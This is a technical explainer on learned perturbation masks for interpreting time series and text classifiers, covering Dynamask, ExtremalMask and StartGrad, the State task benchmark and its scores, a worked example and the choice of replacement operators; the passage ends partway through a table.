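# Learned Perturbation Masks for Time Series and Text Classifiers

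## Masks as explanations, and what changes when the input is a sequence

A learned perturbation mask explains a single prediction of a trained model. An optimisation procedure searches for parts of the input that can be replaced with neutral filler without changing the prediction, and the parts that must stay are the explanation. Researchers first built these masks for image classifiers and later adapted them to sequences. A sequence here is either a series of measurements over time, such as heart rates or sensor readings, or a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words).

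Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, trained a network to predict whether a patient in intensive care will die. They used MIMIC-III, a database of about 40,000 patients from a Boston hospital. The input has one row for each of 48 hours, and each row holds 8 vital signs, 20 laboratory results and the patient's age, gender and ethnicity, for a total of 48 × 31 = 1,488 values. If the network puts the risk of death at 90%, a doctor will want to know which of these values led to that prediction. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, used their method, Dynamask, to fit masks to a network of this kind.

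Clinical series can be far longer than this. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) uses 231 measurements taken every five minutes for a week, or 465,696 values per patient.

The obvious approach is to replace one value at a time and record how much the prediction changes. *ShapeX* (2025) calls this a fixed mask, because the analyst decides beforehand what to hide. This becomes impractical at the scale of Yadav and Subbian's data, and it misses values that matter only in combination. Trying every combination is infeasible, since even 1,488 values have 2<sup>1,488</sup> subsets. A learned mask avoids trying them all by allowing each value to be partly kept and partly replaced, so that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can search for a good mask in small steps.

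### The mask and its two objectives

A mask is an array of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each input value or token. A 1 keeps the input as it is and a 0 replaces it. The explained model is the trained model whose prediction is in question, and its weights stay fixed throughout. The perturbation operator is the rule that says what a masked value turns into. A common operator blends the original value $x_{t,i}$ of feature $i$ at time $t$ with a replacement $b_{t,i}$:

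$$x'_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,b_{t,i}$$

If the heart rate is 120, the replacement is 80 and the mask value is 0.25, the model receives 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 80 = 90.

What counts as a good mask depends on the objective. Write $f$ for the explained model, $\Phi(x,m)$ for the perturbed input and $\mathcal{L}$ for a measure of the distance between two predictions. The preservation objective is to keep as little of the input as possible while the prediction stays close to the original:

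$$\min_m \;\lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1 + \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\,f(\Phi(x,m))\big)$$

The deletion objective is to remove as little as possible while the prediction changes as much as possible:

$$\min_m \;\lambda\,\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 - \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\,f(\Phi(x,m))\big)$$

The term $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask values, so it measures how much of the input is kept, and $\lVert 1-m\rVert_1$ measures how much is removed. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for keeping or removing a value. Both formulas follow the notation of *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023). Under preservation, the explanation consists of the values with a mask near 1, and under deletion, those with a mask near 0. Crabbé and van der Schaar instead invert the mask in their deletion variant, so that 1 marks an important value in both cases.

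The deletion objective is harder to optimise than the preservation objective, which has a definite target in the original prediction. Deletion only requires moving far from that prediction, so Enguehard had to supply a target by pulling the prediction towards the model's output on an all-zero input.

Both objectives come from image classification. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) introduced them as a "deletion game" and a "preservation game" in which a mask blurs regions of a photograph. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) fixed in advance the fraction of the image to keep and searched for the smallest fraction that still maintains the model's score.

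### What a sequence changes

Neighbouring values in a time series are correlated. A patient's heart rate at hour 30 is usually close to the rates at hours 29 and 31, so removing one reading removes very little information. Tonekaboni and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested their own explanations, because deleting a measurement does not delete its effect. Many different masks can therefore do almost equally well. Neighbouring pixels are also similar, but Enguehard argues that information in images is mostly local, while a series can repeat a pattern or depend on something that happened long before, so the value that makes another one redundant may be far away from it.

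The order of the inputs also matters. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a simple trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak and buying just after a trough. It recommends selling after prices of 10, 12 and 11, but recommends no action if the same prices come in the order 10, 11, 12. No single price explains the recommendation to sell, and a method that treats the three as unrelated features misses the pattern the model responds to.

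An input's importance depends on when it occurs as well as on what it measures. A drop in blood pressure may matter a great deal shortly before a cardiac arrest and hardly at all two days earlier. When a model makes a new prediction at every step, a reading can also matter for one prediction and not for the next. Yadav and Subbian studied such a model, which forecasts circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. Many standard methods produced a separate map of important values for every prediction, and maps for predictions five minutes apart differed sharply even though the patient was in circulatory failure at both times. The masks they tried gave one map for the whole stay, which is easier to read. But the comparison used the records of only two patients, and a steadier map is not necessarily more accurate.

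Text poses a different difficulty because words can't be blended the way numbers can. Blending heart rates of 120 and 80 can give 90, which is still a valid heart rate, but no word is one quarter "terrible" and three quarters blank. Text classifiers turn each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a mask can blend embeddings, but the result will generally match no token in the vocabulary. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023), a paper on a software library for such explanations, describes a method for language models that moves from word to word for this reason. Token masks also need a way to handle in-between values.

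### Sufficient and necessary inputs

A part of the input is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything else is replaced, and necessary if the prediction changes when only that part is replaced. When the input contains duplicates, one copy can be sufficient without being necessary, because the other copy preserves the prediction when the first is replaced.

Suppose a model raises an alarm when either of two identical thermometers reads above 38 °C. Both read 39, and the replacement value is 37. Let $\lambda = 0.1$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be 1 if the alarm changes and 0 otherwise. The all-or-nothing masks then score as follows, where lower is better under both objectives.

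| Mask | Model receives | Alarm | Preservation objective | Deletion objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 39, 39 | on | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| (1, 0) | 39, 37 | on | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 37, 39 | on | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 0) | 37, 37 | off | 1.0 | −0.8 |

Either thermometer alone is enough to keep the alarm on, so neither is necessary. Preservation therefore produces two equally good masks, each keeping one thermometer, and the one a user sees depends on arbitrary details of the search, such as its starting point. Deletion selects both thermometers. Replacing one value at a time would find neither, because the alarm stays on in both cases. A low value in a preservation mask is therefore not evidence that the model ignores that input.

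More formal definitions of sufficiency and necessity differ somewhat. In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), a set of inputs is sufficient if the average prediction stays within $\varepsilon$ of the original when the remaining inputs are drawn at random from a chosen distribution. A set is necessary if randomising it brings the average prediction within $\varepsilon$ of what the model gives when every input is random. This is a demanding standard, because the prediction has to lose everything specific to the case. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the predicted class change. It defines the probability of necessity as the chance that replacing the selected values changes the class, given that keeping only those values preserves it. Under either definition, a set can be necessary with one replacement distribution and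 unnecessary with another.

Ma and colleagues argue that existing masks for time series mostly test sufficiency, and they illustrate the risk with an electrocardiogram of a heart attack. The ST elevation is the decisive sign, and ST depression in the opposite leads tends to accompany it. They report that either segment alone preserves the model's diagnosis, but only masking the elevation changes it.

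This can be true, but only under an unstated condition. Masking the elevation leaves the depression and the rest of the trace in place. If the depression alone was enough for the diagnosis, the rest of the trace must be pushing the model the other way. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* calls a set super-sufficient if it stays sufficient no matter which other inputs are kept alongside it. For a small enough tolerance, a super-sufficient set must share at least one input with every necessary set. Otherwise, randomising the necessary set would leave the super-sufficient set intact, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. The depression shares no inputs with the elevation, so it cannot be super-sufficient.

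A recording from an epilepsy dataset provides a more straightforward case. Ma and colleagues compared masks that each selected half of the recording's values, and all of them preserved the prediction well. Removing the half chosen by TimeX, an earlier method that trains a second network to imitate the explained model, lowered the model's confidence by 0.001. Removing the half chosen by their own method lowered it by 0.740. A single recording that they chose themselves is weak evidence about which method is better in general, but it shows that a mask can pass a sufficiency test even when removing the values it selects hardly affects the model's prediction.

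The thermometer example also raises the problem of off-distribution inputs, which are perturbed inputs unlike anything in the explained model's training data. The two thermometers always agreed in that data, but they disagree in the middle rows of the table. The model's response to such an input may reveal little about its behavior on ordinary data. Fong and Vedaldi found that a search for a mask can exploit these inputs. In one photograph, the mask that should have deleted a pole instead drew sharp artificial edges in the sky, which lowered the classifier's score.

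Avoiding unfamiliar combinations altogether also has a drawback, because a test restricted to familiar data can't distinguish between inputs that always vary together in that data. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) gives an example with two such inputs, where a set of inputs is sufficient if it determines the right action in every allowed situation. When only the familiar combinations are allowed, either input is sufficient. When all four combinations are allowed, the first input is necessary and the second is not sufficient.

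### The State task and three scores

Nobody knows which of the 1,488 values the mortality network depends on, so researchers also test masks on artificial series in which they choose the values that matter. The most common such test is the State task, which Tonekaboni and colleagues devised. The version described below is Crabbé and van der Schaar's.

Each series has 200 time steps and three features. At every step the series is in one of two hidden states, which the model never sees. From either state, the published transition probabilities lead to state 0 with probability 0.1 and to state 1 with probability 0.9. The state determines the averages around which the three features vary: 0.1, 1.6 and 0.5 in state 0, and −0.1, −0.4 and −1.5 in state 1. Each feature has a variance of 0.8, and the features are almost uncorrelated within a state. The state also selects the feature that sets the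 label. The probability that the label at time $t$ is 1 is

$$p_t = \begin{cases} 1/(1+e^{-x_{2,t}}) & \text{in state 0} \\ 1/(1+e^{-x_{3,t}}) & \text{in state 1} \end{cases}$$

where $x_{2,t}$ and $x_{3,t}$ are the second and third features. At its average of 1.6, feature 2 gives a label of 1 with probability 0.83 in state 0. At its average of −1.5, feature 3 gives 0.18 in state 1. Feature 1 never sets the label.

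Crabbé and van der Schaar generated 1,000 such series, trained a recurrent network on 800 of them to predict the labels, and fitted masks to the other 200. Exactly one of the three values matters at each step, so a correct mask marks 200 of the 600 values in each series. Tonekaboni and colleagues originally counted a value as important only when the state changes, so their scores measure something different.

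Scores that compare a mask with the right answer start from a threshold, and input values with a mask at or above it count as selected. Precision is the share of selected values that truly matter, and recall is the share of truly important values that the mask selects. AUP and AUR are the precision and recall averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For example, suppose four values have masks of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first and third truly matter. A threshold of 0.5 selects the first two, so precision and recall are both 1/2.

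| Threshold | Values selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | all four | 1/2 | 1 |
| above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| above 0.4, up to 0.6 | 0.9, 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| above 0.6, up to 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1/2 |
| above 0.9 | none | undefined | 0 |

Weighting each row by the width of its range gives an AUR of 0.65. AUR always equals the average mask value over the truly important inputs, here (0.9 + 0.4)/2, so it can also be computed directly. AUP depends on how precision is counted at thresholds above 0.9, where the mask selects nothing and precision is zero divided by zero. Counting it as 0 gives an AUP of 0.63, and counting it as 1 gives 0.73.

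AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends only on how the mask ranks the inputs. One standard way to compute it is to go down the ranking and average the precision at each truly important value. In the example, the important values rank first and third, with precisions of 1 and 2/3, so the AUPRC is 0.83.

Halving every value in the mask leaves the ranking and the AUPRC unchanged but halves the AUR to about 0.33. The AUP becomes 0.32 or 0.87, depending on how one handles the thresholds where precision is undefined, which now cover more than half of the range. AUP and AUR thus measure both whether a mask has found the right inputs and how close its values are to 0 or 1. A high AUR is also easy to get. On the State task, a mask that keeps every input has a perfect AUR of 1 and an AUP of one third.

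## Fitting a mask to one time series

Dynamask is the easiest mask-fitting method to follow because it learns only the mask, while some later methods also learn the replacement values. It needs the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, so an analyst can use it on a network they can run and differentiate, but not on an online service that returns only predictions.

### The Dynamask loop

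The analyst first chooses a perturbation operator and an area, the fraction of input values that the mask is told to keep. The procedure of Crabbé and van der Schaar then has seven steps:

1. Set every entry of the mask to 0.5, so that each value starts out half kept and half replaced.
2. Apply the perturbation operator to get the perturbed series.
3. Run the explained model on the perturbed series and measure how far its output is from the original output. This distance is the error. It is the squared difference for models that output a quantity, and the cross-entropy (a standard distance between predicted probabilities) for classifiers.
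4. Add two penalties to the error. The area penalty rises as the mask departs from the chosen area, and the smoothness penalty rises when the mask jumps between neighbouring time steps.
5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to every mask entry, and move each entry in the direction that lowers the total.
6. Clip any entry that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearer end.
7. Raise the weight of the area penalty slightly and return to step 2.

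Crabbé and van der Schaar repeat the loop about 1,000 times. Each round costs one forward and one backward pass through the explained model. In symbols, steps 5 to 7 are

$$v \leftarrow \alpha v - \eta\,\nabla_m\big(L_e+\lambda_a L_a+\lambda_c L_c\big), \qquad m \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(m+v), \qquad \lambda_a \leftarrow \lambda_a\,\delta^{1/N}$$

Here $L_e$ is the error, $L_a$ and $L_c$ are the area and smoothness penalties, and $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_c$ are their weights. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size, and the momentum $\alpha$ sets how much of the previous step $v$ carries over into the next. The area weight grows by a total factor of $\delta$ over $N$ rounds.

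The usual settings are a learning rate of 1, a momentum of 1, and an area weight that starts at 0.1 and grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold. A hundredfold increase over 1,000 rounds is about 0.46% per round. Early on, the error dominates, so the mask can adjust to the values the model depends on. Later, the area penalty dominates and pushes the mask towards the chosen area, with entries close to 0 or 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar start the weight at 1 in two of their tests on artificial data, where the model depends on only a few features or a few time steps.

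A momentum of 1 is unusual, since neural networks are more often trained with about 0.9, which makes old steps fade. With a momentum of 1, $v$ is the sum of all the gradient steps so far, so an entry that early gradients pushed to 1 will stay there until later gradients cancel that sum.

For the operator that blends a value $x_{t,i}$ with a replacement $b_{t,i}$, the chain rule gives the error's share of the gradient:

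$$\frac{\partial L_e}{\partial m_{t,i}} = \frac{\partial L_e}{\partial x'_{t,i}}\,\big(x_{t,i}-b_{t,i}\big)$$

The error therefore changes a mask entry only if the model responds to the value it masks and the replacement differs from that value. If a heart rate equals its replacement, the error doesn't change its mask entry, however much the model relies on heart rate. The choice of operator thus affects the result from the first step.

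The algorithm printed in the paper has a sign error. It adds the gradient to the mask, but the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss, so gradient descent has to subtract it. The formula above has the corrected sign.

### A fit worked by hand

Take the series (1, 1, 6, 1, 1) and a model that simply returns the third value, so its prediction is 6. The operator replaces a masked value with the average of that value and its two neighbours. For the third value this average is (1 + 6 + 1)/3, or about 2.67. If the mask keeps a fraction $m$ of the third value, the model receives $6m + 2.67(1-m)$, and the squared error is

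$$L_e = \big(6 - 6m - 2.67(1-m)\big)^2 \approx 11.1\,(1-m)^2$$

Keeping none of the third value gives an error of 11.1, keeping half gives 2.8, and keeping all of it gives 0. The other four mask entries have no effect on the error.

We now run the loop with an area of 0.2, or one value out of five, and no smoothness penalty. The area penalty is the squared distance between the mask entries, sorted from lowest to highest, and the target (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The mask starts at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The gradient of the error is −11.1 for the third entry and 0 for the others.

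The area penalty assigns its single "one" to the largest entry, but all five entries are tied. Suppose the sorting routine leaves ties in their original order, so the fifth entry gets the one. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty's gradient is −0.1 for the fifth entry and +0.1 for the rest. The third entry has a total gradient of about −11.0. Subtracting it gives 0.5 + 11.0 = 11.5, which the procedure clips to 1. The fifth entry rises to 0.6 and the other three fall to 0.4.

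From the second step on, the third entry is the largest, so the "one" moves to it and the penalty pushes the fifth entry down with the others. The table leaves out the tiny growth of the area weight over these steps.

| Step | Entries 1, 2 and 4 | Entry 3 | Entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
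| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

After five steps the mask is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which is correct. The fifth entry took longer only because of the tie at the start.

With the printed plus sign, the first step would change the mask's third entry from 0.5 to −10.5, which would be clipped to 0. The error would rise to its maximum of 11.1 and stay there, and the mask would exclude the only value the model uses.

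The example is unusually easy. A learning rate of 1 is far too large for an error this steep, and the fit succeeds only because the correct value for the third entry is at the end of the range, where clipping keeps it from overshooting. Steps this large would jump past a best value of 0.7. A learning rate that works for one model can fail on another whose outputs are on a different scale, so the error should be checked throughout the fit.

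### Searching for the smallest area

The example used the correct area, but in practice nobody knows beforehand how much of a series a model needs. If the area is too small, the mask leaves out inputs the model needs, and if it is too large, the mask includes inputs the model doesn't need.

If the analyst sets the area to 0.4, or two values out of five, the mask will keep the third value, and the penalty will make it keep a second one that the model ignores. The choice of that second value depends on arbitrary details such as the order of ties. If the area is 0, the penalty pulls the third entry down while the error pulls it up. Once the area weight reaches 10, the total loss is lowest when the third entry is about 0.53, which gives an error of 2.5. At a weight of 100, the loss is lowest when the entry is 0.1, which gives an error of 9.

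The extremal mask avoids both mistakes. Crabbé and van der Schaar fit one mask for each of several areas and keep the one with the smallest area whose error is below a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$a^* = \min\{\,a : L_e(m_a) < \varepsilon\,\}$$

In the example, with a threshold of 1, an area of 0 fails while 0.2 and 0.4 both pass, so the search returns the mask for 0.2. The search chooses from the listed areas, so if the list held only 0 and 0.4, it would return the mask for 0.4, which includes one irrelevant value.

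Computing time grows with the number of areas, because each needs its own fit. Ten areas at 1,000 rounds each take 10,000 forward and backward passes to explain one series. Crabbé and van der Schaar report 16 to 21 seconds per series on 2021 hardware for the two tests with few relevant features or time steps. At that rate, 200 series run one after another take about an hour. This speed is acceptable for studying a model but slow for a hospital ward where staff want an explanation with every new prediction.

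The threshold can also be too low for a mask of any area to pass. For the State task, the printed value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.9 times the cross-entropy of the unperturbed prediction with itself. The cross-entropy between an original prediction $p$ and a perturbed prediction $q$ is $-\sum_c p_c \log q_c$, summed over the classes $c$. It is lowest when $q$ equals $p$, and even then it is usually above zero. For example, if the model gives a label of 1 a probability of 0.8, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.50, but the threshold is 0.45.

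The State task therefore has no extremal mask under the printed definitions, and any mask that a program returns must come from some other rule. A mask can reach the threshold if the program compares the perturbed prediction only with the most likely label. In the same example, the unperturbed loss would then be −log 0.8 = 0.22 and the threshold 0.20, so a mask would pass if it raised the probability of that label from 0.80 to at least 0.82. But such a mask makes the model more confident than it was on the full series instead of reproducing its prediction.

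A threshold for cross-entropy should instead be the unperturbed value plus a margin. Subtracting the unperturbed value from the error works equally well, because a perfect match then has an error of 0, as with squared error.

Another rule is to return the mask with the lowest error. Enguehard's library, Time Interpret, uses this rule in its version of Dynamask (*Source code for tint.attr.dynamic_masks*). The program fits the masks for all areas in parallel, sums each area's prediction error over all the series, and keeps the area with the lowest total, without using a threshold.

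This is faster, but it changes what the mask means. Keeping more of a series usually makes it easier to reproduce the prediction, so choosing the area with the lowest error tends to select the largest one on the list. The program also picks one area for all the series. This does no harm on the State task, because exactly a third of the values matter in every series. Among hospital patients, one prediction may depend on a few readings and another on dozens, so a shared area will be wrong for at least one of them.

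### Fitting the deletion objective

Dynamask's deletion variant uses the same loop but inverts the mask to $1-m$ and negates the error, so gradient descent increases the error. In the hand-worked example, the model receives $6 - 3.33m$ and the error is $11.1\,m^2$. At $m = 0.5$, the gradient of the negative error is again −11.1, so the first step is the same and the fit selects the same value.

After that, the pull on the third entry under preservation is $22.2\,(1-m)$, which shrinks as the entry approaches 1. Under deletion, the pull is $22.2\,m$, which grows as the entry rises. An entry that rises early is therefore pulled increasingly hard, while an entry at 0 is not pulled at all.

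Classifiers add another difficulty because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose a model originally gave a class a probability near 1, and the mask has already lowered it to 0.01. Lowering it further to 0.0001 raises the cross-entropy by another 4.6, although the model had already stopped predicting that class. The fit can keep improving its objective in this way by removing values that have little to do with the original prediction.

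Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, avoids this through its all-zero target. Despite its name, it penalizes each value it keeps or removes instead of searching for the smallest area, and it trains a second network to supply the replacements. On the State task, Enguehard found that preservation reached an AUP of 0.885 and an AUR of 0.781, while deletion reached 0.346 and 0.863.

Despite its high AUR, the deletion mask hardly distinguished relevant values from irrelevant ones. Its AUP of 0.346 is barely above the one third that a mask gets for marking every value. *Reproducibility Study of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"* (Cadigan, Skaisgiris and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the claim that preservation works better. It found some discrepancies but generally supported the original paper.

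Even so, the fault seems to lie less in the deletion objective than in one term of its loss. The original loss contains a penalty that pulls the learned replacements towards zero:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),f(0)\big) + \lambda_1\lVert 1-m\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert g(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $g(x)$ is the output of the replacement network. The target is also the output for an all-zero input, so the fit can match it exactly by replacing every value with zero. Only the penalty for removing values, weighted by $\lambda_1$, counteracts this. That would explain a mask that marks nearly everything.

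*On the Reproducibility of "Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions"* (Bant, Divák and colleagues, 2024) revised the deletion loss, and *Start Smart* (Uendes, Yu and Hoogendoorn, 2025) adopted the revision. The last term becomes $\lambda_2\lVert g(x)-x\rVert_2^2$, which penalizes replacements that are far from the original values, so setting the whole series to zero is no longer advantageous.

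With this term and the usual starting value of 0.5, Uendes and colleagues measured an AUP of 0.870 and an AUR of 0.752 for deletion on the State task. The scores for preservation were 0.856 and 0.742, so the large gap between deletion and preservation had disappeared.

Preservation kept its advantage over deletion on the switch-feature task, which Uendes and colleagues also used. In this task, one of three hidden states selects the feature that sets the label, and the features vary smoothly over time. Preservation reached an AUP of 0.986 and an AUR of 0.748, against 0.932 and 0.629 for deletion. Preservation is still the safer default, but the original score of 0.346 is poor evidence that deletion cannot work on time series.

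### Where the search starts

The convention of starting every mask entry at 0.5 predates Dynamask. Fong and colleagues started their image masks at 0.5 and let the optimisation bring them to the target area. Because this treats all values alike, the optimisation uses its first iterations to find differences that a single gradient computation could have shown.

Uendes and colleagues introduced StartGrad in *Start Smart*. Before the fit begins, StartGrad computes the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each input value and converts the absolute values of these gradients into quantiles between 0 and 1. It uses the quantiles as the starting mask, and the fit then runs as usual.

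Suppose five values have gradients of size 0.02, 0.9, 0.05, 0.1 and 3. Setting their starting mask values by rank gives 0, 0.75, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Dividing by the largest gradient instead would give about 0.01, 0.3, 0.02, 0.03 and 1, so one outlier would leave the other four values mostly masked. Uendes and colleagues chose quantiles because gradient sizes tend to be heavily skewed.

They also prove two results about the starting mask. Both concern the sum of the prediction error and the penalty for kept values before the first step, so they don't cover the final mask. One compares StartGrad with a mask of random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Both masks keep half of the input on average, but StartGrad keeps the values to which the model is most sensitive. If the model is close to linear around the input, StartGrad's expected sum is no higher than the random mask's.

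But Dynamask and ExtremalMask start at a constant 0.5, as Uendes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, and beating a random start does not imply beating a constant one. The constant start is better, for example, when two values have almost equal gradients and are equally far from their replacements. StartGrad fully keeps one value and fully replaces the other, while the constant start moves each halfway to its replacement. If fully replacing one value is a change of 1, the approximate error under the ordinary Euclidean distance, which the proof allows, is 1 for StartGrad and $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} = 0.71$ for the constant start.

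The other result compares StartGrad with a mask of all ones. For a classifier with at least two classes and $d$ input values, StartGrad has the lower expected total whenever the penalty weight is at least $2 \cdot 2^{1/p}/d$, where $p$ specifies how the error is measured. For a State series with 600 values and $p = 1$, this threshold is about 0.0067. The proof doesn't use the gradients, only the fact that the mask keeps about half as much as a mask of ones. Uendes and colleagues note that a random start has the same advantage.

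The case for StartGrad on time series therefore rests on experiments. Uendes and colleagues ran ExtremalMask from three starting points, using the revised deletion loss, and averaged over five runs. These are the AUP scores on the State task:

| Objective | Starting mask | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation | all 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.800 | 0.856 |
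| Preservation | all 1 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.860 |
| Preservation | StartGrad | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.861 |
| Deletion | all 0.5 | 0.630 | 0.712 | 0.870 |
| Deletion | all 1 | 0.824 | 0.895 | 0.916 |
| Deletion | StartGrad | 0.843 | 0.895 | 0.925 |

Under preservation, StartGrad saves time but does not improve the final mask. Its AUP and AUR after 100 steps are higher than those of the 0.5 start after 500 steps (for AUR, 0.749 against 0.742). By step 500, the three starts are within one standard deviation of each other. The switch-feature task shows the same pattern. The paper's speedup of 6.73 comes from a method for images and does not apply to these fits.

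Under deletion on the State task, StartGrad improves the final AUP from 0.870 to 0.925, with standard deviations of about 0.025. But starting from a mask of all ones reaches 0.916, so most of this gain comes from abandoning the 0.5 start and doesn't require gradients. All ones isn't a safe substitute for StartGrad, though, because on the switch-feature task with deletion it ends at 0.755, compared with 0.932 for the 0.5 start and 0.948 for StartGrad.

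These differences show that 500 steps do not always erase the effect of the starting point. Uendes and colleagues also reversed the gradient ranking, so that the most sensitive values started with the lowest mask values, and the fit did not recover. When they shuffled the gradients to remove any information, the results matched those from a uniform start. An analyst can check for this problem by fitting the same series from two or three starting points. If the masks differ but have about the same error, the series may contain interchangeable values, like the two thermometers earlier. If one mask has a clearly higher error, its search probably got stuck.

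### Software

Crabbé has published the original method as a Python package, *Dynamask*, under the MIT licence. Enguehard notes some problems in the original Dynamask code in a footnote, so scores from the two implementations may differ.

Time Interpret includes both Dynamask and ExtremalMask (*Source code for tint.attr.extremal_mask*), which work with PyTorch models. Its Dynamask makes 100 passes over the data by default, while Crabbé and van der Schaar use about 1,000, so users need to raise that number to reproduce the published method. For each series, a user can get an extremal mask by running the program once per area and applying a threshold to the errors.

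The program can also fit a separate mask for each time step of a series, using only the values up to that step. This suits a model that makes a new prediction every hour, but it takes a lot of computation, since a 48-hour record becomes 48 separate inputs. Uendes and colleagues have also released their code for StartGrad.

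## Choosing what replaces a masked value

A mask tests whether a model's prediction depends on the difference between a value and its replacement, so the same reading can look essential with one operator and irrelevant with another. Suppose a patient's heart rate is 120. If the operator replaces it with 80, a typical rate for other patients, the mask tests whether the prediction depends on the heart racing. If the operator replaces it with 118, the average of the surrounding hours, the mask only tests whether the prediction depends on a fluctuation of two beats per minute.

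Crabbé and van der Schaar set two conditions for a perturbation operator. The change to a value must depend smoothly on that value's own mask entry, so that gradient descent can adjust the entries separately, and a mask entry of 1 must leave the value unchanged. An operator is dynamic if it computes the replacement from the same feature's values at nearby times. Replacing values with zero is static because the replacement doesn't depend on the series.

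### The standard operators

Most operators blend the original value with a replacement $b_{t,i}$ and differ only in what they use for $b_{t,i}$. In the table, $N$ is the number of training series, $T$ is the number of time steps, and $W$ is the number of steps an average covers in each direction.

| Replacement | Formula for $b_{t,i}$ | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | The model treats zero as "no information" |
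| Dataset mean | $\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{n,t'} x^{(n)}_{t',i}$ | An average case is a neutral reference |
| The series' own time average | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t'} x_{t',i}$ | Only departures from this series' usual level matter |
| Moving average | $\frac{1}{2W+1}\sum_{t'=t-W}^{t+W} x_{t',i}$ | Only departures from nearby values matter |
| Past-only average | $\frac{1}{W+1}\sum_{t'=t-W}^{t} x_{t',i}$ | The same, when later values are not yet known |
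| Random draw | $b_{t,i}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_{t,i},\sigma^2_{t,i})$ | Each value can vary independently of the others |
| Learned replacement | $\mathrm{NN}(x)_{t,i}$ | A network can find an uninformative replacement |

Analysts usually standardise clinical features by subtracting the dataset mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Zero then represents the dataset mean, so the first two rows of the table describe the same operator. On raw data the two operators are very different, since a heart rate of 0 is far from neutral.

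In *ARTA*, Hojjati and Armanfard (2026) train an anomaly detector to withstand masks designed to raise its anomaly score. They replace each masked value with that sensor's average over time because this keeps the signal's scale and avoids artificial jumps, which would easily trigger the detector. This works for a sensor that stays near a fixed level. But if a sensor moves from 0 to 10 halfway through the series, its average is 5, and replacing one of the tens with 5 creates an artificial dip.

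*CoLaX* (2026) instead fills a masked segment by linear interpolation, which avoids spikes at the segment's edges. This assumes that nothing important happened between the two ends.

The temporal Gaussian blur works differently, because the mask sets the width of an average instead of a blending proportion:

$$x'_{t,i}=\frac{\sum_{t'} x_{t',i}\,g(t-t')}{\sum_{t'} g(t-t')},\qquad g(s)=e^{-s^2/(2\sigma^2)},\qquad \sigma=\sigma_{\max}(1-m_{t,i})$$

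When the mask is 1, the width is zero and the value doesn't change. As the mask falls, the average takes in more of the surrounding values, with less weight on distant ones. Using the blur, like using the moving average, means assuming that only local detail matters. The blur also takes more computation. On a series of 2,016 steps, the length that Yadav and Subbian used, the full blur sums 2,016 terms for each value, while a moving average with $W=10$ sums 21.

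### Where local averages fail

A model that raises an alarm when the average exceeds 2 will raise one for the series (3, 3, 3, 3, 3). The moving average, the past-only average, the blur, the series' own time average and linear interpolation all replace each 3 with 3, so the perturbed series is identical to the original whatever the mask contains. The error therefore has zero gradient with respect to the mask, and a penalty on kept values drives every mask entry to 0. This suggests that none of the values affect the model's output, although the alarm depends entirely on their level. With a replacement of 0, the alarm stays on only if at least four of the five values are kept, so the mask shows that the level matters.

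This failure affects real clinical models such as the mortality network described earlier, which receives the patient's age, gender and ethnicity again at each of the 48 hours. These three rows are constant and make up 144 of its 1,488 inputs. A mask fitted using any average over time as the replacement cannot show that the network relies on age.

A moving average can also fail to perturb a steady trend. In the series (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), the moving average at the third step is (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3, which is the original value. Only the ends of the series change. The past-only average with $W=1$ gives 2.5 at that step, so it perturbs the trend slightly.

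Local averages also include the value they are supposed to hide. With $W=1$, a fully masked value still has a weight of one third in the moving average and one half in the past-only average.

The blur keeps even more than a third when its width is 1. The Gaussian weights for a fully masked point are:

| Distance in time steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.0000 | 0.6065 | 0.1353 | 0.0111 | 0.0003 |

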